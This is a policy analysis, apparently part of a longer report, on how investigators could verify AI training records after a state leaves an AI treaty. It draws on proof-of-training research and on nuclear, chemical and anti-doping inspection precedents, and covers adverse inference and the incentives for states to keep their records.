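When investigators replay the training between two checkpoints, their result will rarely match the recorded one exactly, even if everyone is honest. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them matters. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums among thousands of small processors, and different chips split them differently. The resulting rounding differences are tiny at first but build up over many training steps.

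Investigators therefore need a tolerance wide enough to allow for honest rounding but too narrow to hide cheating. In 2026, three groups tested ways of setting one.

| | Nguyen and colleagues | *OVIG* | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier repeats | Ten random stretches of 50 steps | Random stretches, up to 2,000 steps long in the cost tests | A few layers of the model over 4 to 16 steps |
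| Main comparison | Final weights | Gradients, the adjustments the training algorithm would make next | Weights and intermediate results |
| Largest model | 500,000 parameters | 4 billion parameters, with 25 million of them being trained in the cost tests | 14 billion parameters |
| Extra cost | The whole check costs 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as retraining | 14.3% more computing than unchecked training | Training the largest model takes 11% to 28% longer |

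Nguyen and colleagues trained 1,620 models in their main experiment, some honestly and some not. Their checks rejected every run in which the developer had tampered with the gradients or used false labels, because such cheating affects every stretch of a run. When the developer had invented only the last tenth of a run, 31% to 47% of runs passed, depending on the type of model. None passed when the developer had invented half of the run. For one type of image model, the checks also rejected 4.4% of the honest runs, and rounding differences were large enough that one partly invented stretch fell within the tolerance.

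*OVIG* set its tolerance by repeating honest training on ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. With unchanged training settings, the test wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest steps. It detected every shortcut tested, such as skipping part of the data or secretly using less precise numbers. Attempts to change a model's answers while staying within the tolerance all failed. An older test that compares weights did much worse on long stretches of training. On one language model, it missed all such attacks over a stretch of 2,000 steps.

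Jin and colleagues' system, AFTUNE, is the closest to what a treaty needs, because the model's owner doesn't have to hand over the weights. A protected area of a processor on the owner's premises repeats one small block and reports only whether it matches. For the 14-billion-parameter model, each block took between 30 seconds and two minutes. The system also stores at least 179 gigabytes of intermediate results for every 2,048 training examples. Its security depends on the protected hardware, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips would withstand a well-resourced government.

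The three groups were mostly thinking of a company that does less work than its customer paid for or spoils the result, whereas a state that breaks a training limit does more work than it declared. Replay can still expose extra training added to a declared run, because the recorded steps won't lead from one checkpoint to the next. It also shows how long the declared work should have taken. If a job logged at five hours takes three when replayed on the same chips, investigators need an explanation for the other two.

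A completely hidden run has no transcript, so investigators can only test the cover story. They do this by giving the declared model the customers' text and checking whether it produces the recorded answers. Jin and colleagues found that when inference used a common 16-bit number format, honest rounding differences were large enough to hide deliberate manipulation, and they recommend at least 32-bit numbers. Commercial services often use 16 bits or fewer because it is cheaper.

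### Frontier scale

The largest model in these tests was about one-seventieth the size of a trillion-parameter model, and the SciCheck models were two million times smaller. A trillion-parameter model's 14-terabyte checkpoint would fill the memory of 175 H100s with 80 gigabytes each.

Checking also takes a lot of computing. An hour of training on 10,000 H100s takes ten hours to repeat in a trusted data centre with 1,000. For a 95% chance of noticing that a tenth of a run's records are false, investigators have to repeat 29 such hours, which would take 12 days. This is practical for one disputed run but not for every run in a state's history.

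Drafters should also exempt these checks from the agreement's limits. Repeating one hour of training on 10,000 H100s would take 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, so the verification body would need advance approval under the MIRI draft.

### Repeating it ten years later

The researchers replayed training while the chips and software were still current. Under the model clause, investigators might have to do this ten years after the state's exit, for a run that was already several years old when the state left.

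The original software will be difficult to reassemble. Cesarano and Monperrus examined a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems, and found that they depend on 11,508 software packages containing about 392 million lines of code. The state should keep the package files themselves, not just a list of names and versions, because some packages will have vanished from the internet by the time anyone needs them. It should also keep the drivers and the chips' internal software. At 40 bytes a line, the 392 million lines take up about 16 gigabytes, which is easy to store.

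Old chips are more of a problem. The *OVIG* paper warns that a tolerance may no longer be valid after substantial changes to the hardware or numerical software. The storage-saving version of AFTUNE recomputes missing checkpoints, which must match the originals exactly, so it requires consistent hardware and software. The verification body should therefore set aside a few hundred chips of each major type, with spare parts. It may not have to buy them, because whoever takes custody of a leaving state's clusters under the MIRI draft could keep some of those chips in working order.

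If no original chips survive, investigators can rerun the training on new chips and measure how much difference from the records to allow. To do this, they repeat a stretch of training whose records everyone accepts as accurate, ideally one that inspectors watched while the state was a member, and see how far the new result differs from the recorded one. They then allow a similar difference when they check the disputed stretches. Inspectors should record several stretches for this purpose at each large site before the state leaves.

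Someone must also know how to rerun the training. Large training runs depend on launch scripts, passwords and unwritten habits, and the engineers may have moved on or be afraid to talk. The best precaution is to have people who have never seen the system repeat part of a run during the notice period, using only the archive. If they get stuck, they can still ask the staff.

No verification body could do all of this now. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. But preserving the material is simpler than replaying it, and states can start preserving it before the replay methods are ready.

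### Following up the gaps

By this stage investigators should have a short list of sites and dates they can't explain from the records, and they can ask people about them. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for a wide range of claims. Specific questions are better than general ones such as "Did you ever break the agreement?", which people can answer with a rehearsed denial. For example, investigators could ask a shift manager why 10,000 chips have no entries from 3 to 8 March, and then ask two colleagues separately. If all three mention a cooling failure, investigators can look for the repair bill that should exist.

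Other companies may also have relevant records. A set of 10,000 H100s draws about 7 megawatts at full load and far less when idle, so investigators could use the electricity supplier's meter readings to disprove a claim that the chips were switched off. The readings can't confirm or disprove the engineer's story, because chips that serve customers also use a lot of power. To check that story, investigators could ask the internet carriers how much data was sent out. If 10,000 chips serve customers at full speed in the wasteful format that Cankaya and colleagues assume, they send out about 4 gigabytes a second. If a carrier measured a hundredth of that, investigators would have good reason to doubt the log. They could also ask the supposed customers whether they bought the service.

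Daley sketches a scheme in which a joint secretariat compares records of chip use with chip inventories and other monitoring, and asks for managed access to a site when the evidence suggests a breach. Intelligence from the remaining parties can help the secretariat choose the site. But a government may not want to reveal how it obtained a tip, and the leaving state will suspect that the tip is forged. Investigators should therefore use tips mainly to decide which committed records to open, so that any finding is based on evidence the state itself deposited.

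### How inspectors checked South Africa's uranium

IAEA inspectors carried out a similar reconstruction in South Africa from 1991 to 1993. The country joined the NPT in July 1991 and gave the agency an inventory of its nuclear material that autumn, without mentioning that it had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining. But inspectors knew that a pilot plant near Pretoria had enriched uranium for more than a decade without inspections, and the agency's members had asked for assurance that the inventory was complete.

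Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that makes a bomb possible. It doesn't create or destroy any, so the uranium-235 entering a plant must equal the amount in the product plus the amount in the leftover uranium, known as tails. Inspectors can use this to check a declared stock. Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, and makes a product that is 90% uranium-235. If the tails contain 0.3%, the plant must have made about 4.6 kilograms of product. If they contain 0.4%, it made only about 3.5. So an error of 0.1 percentage points in measuring the tails can lead inspectors to miss about a quarter of the product, or to count product that was never made.

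The inspectors' first balance did not add up. Like the samples that contradicted North Korea's declaration, the discrepancy could have meant hidden material, but it could also have come from poor measurements, since the operators had little reason to analyse their tails carefully. The inspectors went through the plant's daily operating records to work out what it could have produced, allowing for interruptions such as an accident in 1979 that stopped the production of weapons-grade uranium for nearly two years.

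In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about South Africa's nuclear weapons. By then the government had destroyed the designs and many other documents from the programme. This made it harder to reconstruct how the programme had worked, but the inspectors mainly wanted to know how much highly enriched uranium the country had made. The enrichment plant's logbooks had survived, as had accounts of the uranium sent to the weapons builders and returned. In September 1993 the IAEA reported that the plant's output was consistent with the declared inventory. It did not claim certainty, because some doubt is unavoidable when a country has run a large nuclear programme for years without inspections.

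The inspectors needed more than the logbooks to reach this result. South Africa let them visit sites it had not declared, including former weapons buildings, and made the people who had run the programme available to explain the records. It had given up its weapons and wanted other countries to believe that it had. A state that has just left an AI agreement will usually have no such motive, though a later government that wants to rejoin might.

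The computation in a training run also leaves no equivalent of the tails, the leftover uranium that was still in its containers years later and that anyone could measure again. Investigators can therefore correct errors in the usage logs only from other records.

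## Judging missing, altered or refused records

Suppose the investigators in the engineer's story find that the usage logs for 3 to 8 March are missing, and the state blames a disk failure. What the remaining parties can conclude depends on how the logs went missing and whether compliant states lose logs too.

### Sorting the cases

| What investigators find | What it supports by itself | What would separate guilt from disorder |
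|---|---|---|
| An accident or attack destroyed the records | A breach of the duty to keep, unless the event was beyond the state's control | The broken disks, repair bills, the date of the loss, the second sealed set |
| The records no longer match their commitments | Something changed them after the deposit | Backups, the number of files affected, whether the changed text still makes sense |
| The state refuses to produce records that the closing statement lists | A breach of the duty to produce | Its answer to an offer of narrower access |
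| Nothing shows that the records ever existed | A breach only if the treaty required the state to make them | Logs from similar sites, power readings, interviews |

Timing helps expose a faked accident. A disk that failed two years before anyone asked about the March records is less suspicious than one that failed a week after the request. Inspectors labelled the disks during the notice period, so they can ask to see the broken one.

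A mismatch can also have an innocent cause. One wrong bit on an ageing disk changes a file's hash, and so does a software upgrade that rewrites every date in a new format. But a failing disk usually leaves gibberish, and an upgrade changes all the files in the same way. If one log among thousands has changed and is still readable, somebody probably edited it.

Anti-doping investigators found edits of this kind in data from Moscow. In 2017 a whistleblower gave the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) a copy of the Moscow laboratory's database. Russia handed over the official version in January 2019. Because investigators had the earlier copy to compare it with, they could prove that someone had deleted positive tests and inserted fake messages to incriminate the laboratory's former director.

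Investigators can test a refusal by asking for less. They could offer to read the logs inside the data centre, or ask for a single entry that contains no code or customer text. If the state refuses that too, the need to protect secrets is a poor explanation for its refusal.

Records that may never have existed are the hardest to judge. For registered chips, the hourly grid removes most of the doubt because an empty leaf is itself a breach. For other records, such as repair tickets, investigators can check whether the same company kept them at its other sites.

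### Adverse inference

When a party withholds evidence, a court may draw an adverse inference, meaning it concludes that the evidence would have harmed that party. This is related to a broader rule about proof against states from the International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949).

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. It alleged that Yugoslavia had laid them in collusion with Albania, but the International Court of Justice held that such a serious charge needed more certainty than Britain's evidence provided.

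Britain also argued that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. The International Court of Justice reasoned that a state's exclusive control of its territory may make direct proof impossible, so it allowed the victim "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The mines' presence alone did not make Albania responsible or shift the burden of proof. But Albania had watched the strait closely, and experts who visited the coast reported that lookouts would have seen the minelayers. The judges concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships.

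A leaving state has exclusive control over its data centres, so the remaining parties could rely on emails, power readings and the accounts of former staff. They would still have to prove their case, and missing logs alone would not prove it.

A leaving state could also quote the judgment to defend a refusal to hand over records. The court had asked Britain for the secret naval orders behind its ships' passage, and Britain refused on security grounds. The court drew no conclusion from the refusal beyond what the events themselves showed.

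Arbitrators draw adverse inferences more readily. The International Bar Association's rules on evidence, which many tribunals follow, allow the inference when a party fails to produce a requested document without a satisfactory explanation. Jeremy Sharpe, a lawyer, derived stricter conditions from the awards of the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal. The party that wants the inference must first produce all its own evidence and make a plausible case. The inference must fit the other facts, and the opponent must have access to the missing document and know that the tribunal expects it.

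For an AI agreement, the argument would run as follows:

1. The state had the record.
2. It could have produced the record when the verification body asked.
3. It knew that it had to, and that a failure would count against it.
4. If the record had cleared the state, the state would have produced it.
5. So the record probably would not have cleared the state.

The closing statement can establish the first premise, tests of the archive support the second, and the treaty's text supplies the third. The fourth concerns a government's motives, which no commitment or seal can establish.

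### Iraq's missing weapons

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles and destroy them under international supervision. Iraq declared some, but that summer it secretly destroyed many of the others, along with many of the papers about them. It admitted in 1992 that it had destroyed missiles and chemical weapons, but denied until July 1995 that it had produced biological weapons.

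A month later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. He told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed everything. Iraq then led the inspectors to a chicken farm where boxes held more than half a million pages of documents, and blamed Kamel for hiding them.

Inspectors dug up fragments and compared documents to account for all but two of the 819 Scud missiles that Iraq had imported from the Soviet Union. They had less success with anthrax. Iraq said it had made 8,500 litres and destroyed it all in 1991, but it had no convincing evidence of this. In February 2003 Hans Blix, head of the UN's new inspection body for Iraq, told the Security Council that it should neither assume that unaccounted-for weapons existed nor rule it out. The American and British governments treated the gaps as signs of concealment and invaded in March. The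 Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that then searched the country, found old munitions but no stockpiles. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

The second premise failed because Iraq could not produce papers it had burned. The fourth failed because Iraq's leaders had reasons besides hiding weapons to leave the matter unclear. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam wanted Iran to believe he might still have such weapons. Officials also had their own fears. Rihab Taha, a leading scientist in the biological programme, told American investigators after the invasion that her team had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces in 1991 and had been afraid to admit it.

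The inspectors' suspicion was still reasonable. Iraq had broken the Security Council's order by destroying weapons in secret, and it had lied about its biological programme for four years. But it was a mistake to conclude that Iraq still had the anthrax because it could not account for it. Similarly, missing logs from March would support a finding that the leaving state broke its duty to keep records, but they would not by themselves show that its chips trained a banned model, let alone that it has the model today.

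### How much a gap should count

The more often compliant states lose their logs, the less missing logs suggest a breach. Suppose that 10 of every 100 states leaving the agreement have broken the training limit, and that eight of those 10 cannot produce the relevant logs. If 40% of the 90 compliant states have also lost theirs, that adds 36 states. Only eight of the 44 states without logs broke the limit, so missing logs raise the probability of a breach from 10% to 18%.

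In general, if a share *q* of compliant states lose their logs, Bayes' rule gives

probability of a breach = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × *q*).

| Compliant states that lose their logs | Probability of a breach when logs are missing |
|---|---|
| 40% | 18% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 2% | 82% |

These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But the table suggests that drafters can strengthen the inference most by making innocent losses rare. A second sealed set of records and tested copies would help more than a strongly worded presumption of guilt.

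A loss confined to the days in the engineer's story is much stronger evidence than the loss of a whole archive. If a disk failure wipes out five consecutive days at random from ten years of logs, the chance that it touches the five days in the story is about one in 400. Before relying on such a gap, investigators must rule out that the engineer knew about it, because a false accuser could choose dates for which the state has no logs.

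### Iran since June 2025

Iran's current dispute with the IAEA involves both the effects of an attack and a refusal by Iran. Iran had already withheld the agency's camera recordings for years. On 12 June 2025 it declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Israel and the United States began a 12-day bombing campaign that day, which made the visit impossible, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Seventeen months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

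Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a July 2025 law, citing security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the strikes, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). The agency has not been able to verify Iran's highly enriched uranium since the first war, and a second began in February 2026.

According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said in September that "granting safe access to such facilities is materially impossible". His wording resembles a defence in international law that can excuse a state from a duty when an event beyond its control makes performance materially impossible. The *Rainbow Warrior* arbitrators rejected this defence when France raised it, because greater difficulty or expense is not enough.

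The defence would have been sound for Isfahan on 13 June 2025, but it has weakened since. In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA's board that there was "no current technical reason" to keep inspectors out (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026). Damage also cannot explain a refusal at undamaged sites, and the same four governments complained in a joint statement that Iran had allowed no access to any nuclear facility in the period before the September board meeting (*NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). Iran could also report on its uranium in writing without admitting anyone, and the board demanded such a declaration in June (Dawn, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks*, 2026).

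Still, Iran has a reason unrelated to building a bomb to withhold even a written account, because the account could tell its enemies where to strike. On 31 October Trump said that the United States still had to deal with one or two targets, including an underground nuclear site (刁 and 沙达提, *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》*, 2026). The United States has also offered up to $20 million for information on the nuclear programme. Iran complained about the offer in a letter to the IAEA and asked the agency to protect confidential information (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). Najafi argues that holding Iran responsible for the gap blames the victim (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

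A fair judge could find that Iran is breaking its duty to report without concluding that it is making a weapon. The IAEA made a similarly limited claim in November, when it called its lack of information "a matter of proliferation concern".

The board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in June 2025, before the bombing, over uranium traces at undeclared sites. It then repeatedly put off reporting the breach to the Security Council. On 9 September 2026 it voted to report it by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions and Russia, China and Niger against. The Council met on 27 October, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto sanctions.

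Iranian politicians have talked more openly about leaving the NPT. Lawmakers sent a withdrawal bill to parliament's leadership in September, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, asked the authorities to consider withdrawal. Three days later the foreign ministry said Iran would honour its NPT obligations as long as it remained a party. Since September, inspectors have visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. On 23 November a senior lawmaker called inspections of the bombed sites "entirely unreasonable", according to Press TV's *Tehran rejects IAEA's 'entirely unreasonable' inspection of bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

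If Iran leaves, the IAEA will start the notice period without a current inventory. An AI agreement could face the same problem if a state shut inspectors out a year before giving notice. The rule that stops the notice period while a state refuses access would help, since the state could not lawfully leave without first letting inspectors in.

### Why a state would keep its promise after leaving

Storage is cheap, so a state with no violations to hide needs only a modest incentive to keep some sealed disks for ten years, while a state that broke the agreement needs a much stronger one.

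Assets held abroad can help enforce a ruling, though sometimes very slowly. Albania refused to pay the £843,947 that the International Court of Justice awarded Britain over the mined destroyers. Britain in turn blocked the return of Albanian gold that German forces had looted in the Second World War. In 1992, after communist rule had ended, Albania agreed to pay $2 million and Britain agreed to release about 1.6 tonnes of gold.

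An AI agreement could have each member deposit assets with a neutral custodian when it joins. After a member leaves, the custodian would return its assets in stages as inspectors confirmed that the seals were intact. With ten equal yearly payments, only a tenth of the deposit would still be at stake in the last year, so the custodian should keep at least half until the end. Members would have to agree to this beforehand, because a government that thinks others have taken its money will not see repayment as a reward. Iran, for example, lists the release of its frozen assets among its conditions for ending the war, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). No plausible deposit would sway a great power on a matter it considers vital. Russia kept fighting in Ukraine after Western governments froze about $300 billion of its reserves in 2022.

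The remaining parties can hardly reward a departing state with large shipments of chips, because the MIRI draft tries to leave such a state unable to train dangerous AI. They could sell it spare parts for small permitted systems, or let its companies rent monitored computing in member states, and stop if the state broke a seal. This would matter to a country that imports its chips, but much less to China or the United States.

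The remaining parties give up almost nothing by offering good terms for re-entry. They could readmit a state with intact records within months, and require a state without them to undergo a full recount and several years of extra inspections. The offer works only on a government that expects to return, or expects its successor to. It can also encourage forgery. WADA reinstated Russia's anti-doping agency in 2018 on condition that it hand over the Moscow laboratory's data. Russia delivered the data, but the condition also gave someone a reason to remove incriminating evidence first.

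Reciprocal access would appeal to a state that left because it suspected another member of cheating. While it provided its own records, it could ask the verification body to check a named facility in a remaining state, covering only dates when both were members. The body would report the result without handing over the data, so the departing state would not resume receiving the secrets that members stopped sharing with it when it gave notice of withdrawal.

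Sanctions have a mixed record. Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003, partly to end its isolation. In 2011, rebels with NATO air support overthrew and killed its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korea has cited his fate as a reason to keep its own weapons. The UN sanctions on Iran that returned in 2025 have not brought inspectors back to the bombed sites, though the wars make it hard to tell what effect the sanctions have had.

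If the remaining parties presume guilt when a state doesn't produce its records, a compliant state has a reason to produce them only if it believes they will clear it. Iraq had reason to doubt this in 1997, when US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. The presumption may not persuade a guilty state either. If the parties presume a training run twice the permitted size and the real run was a hundred times the permitted size, the state does better by withholding its records. A harsher presumption would remove that advantage, but it would also punish compliant states that had lost their files.

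The remaining parties can avoid this dilemma by preparing their defences as if the state had used the missing five days to train the largest model it could, without publicly claiming that it did.

### What exit cannot take away

These incentives are weakest for a powerful state with something serious to hide. A critic could reasonably argue that a duty that continues after a state leaves the agreement can't be enforced.

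A state that wipes every disk the day after it leaves the agreement cannot alter or delete the records it has already deposited abroad, and investigators can check those records without its help.

The critic is right about the transcripts and the sampled customer text, which stay in the country. The remedy is to test more log entries while the state is still a member. If inspectors check one randomly chosen hour of declared customer service at each large site every week, the chance that at least one check falls within a five-day run is between 59% and 71%, depending on whether the run crosses from one week into the next. Whether the inspectors recognise the entry as false depends on how well the replay methods work.

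The duty to keep records after exit is still worth including because it requires little of states and some will honour it. But negotiators should not give up pre-exit checks to get it.

### A scale of responses

Missing records alone should never lead to more than a public finding, a withheld deposit and cautious planning. Anything harsher should require independent evidence.

| Finding | Response | What ends it |
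|---|---|---|
| Records are late, or a few files are damaged | Written questions and a search for backups, with a 30-day limit | An explanation that fits the other evidence |
| The state documents an accident or attack | No penalty; investigators turn to interviews, copies abroad and power readings | They close the inquiry and note the gap |
| The state cannot explain a loss, or refuses even narrow access | A public finding that it broke the duty to keep or produce; the custodian withholds the next payment; governments plan for the worst case | The state produces the records, or investigators reconstruct them |
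| Someone altered or deleted the disputed records, and independent evidence points to a banned run | A finding that the run probably took place; the state loses its deposit and chip trade and faces stricter terms for re-entry | Full disclosure and a new count of chips and models |
| Independent evidence shows that the state is using or training a dangerous model | Sanctions, and the MIRI draft's protective actions if its separate conditions are met | Inspectors confirm that the danger has ended |

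The treaty should set the deadlines for the milder steps in advance. The IAEA's board took 15 months after its finding against Iran to report the country to the Security Council. The four Western governments say that this patience did not improve Iran's cooperation. Iran has hardly changed course since the vote either, so this case does not show that a faster referral would have worked. But if a custodian withholds a payment automatically, no vote is needed and nobody can veto the step.

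The treaty also has to specify who judges a state's conduct. Under the MIRI draft, if the United States or China left while they were the Executive Council's only members, the remaining one would alone judge its rival. The arbitrators in the model clause could at least decide whether the leaving state broke its duties over records, since that state helps to choose them.
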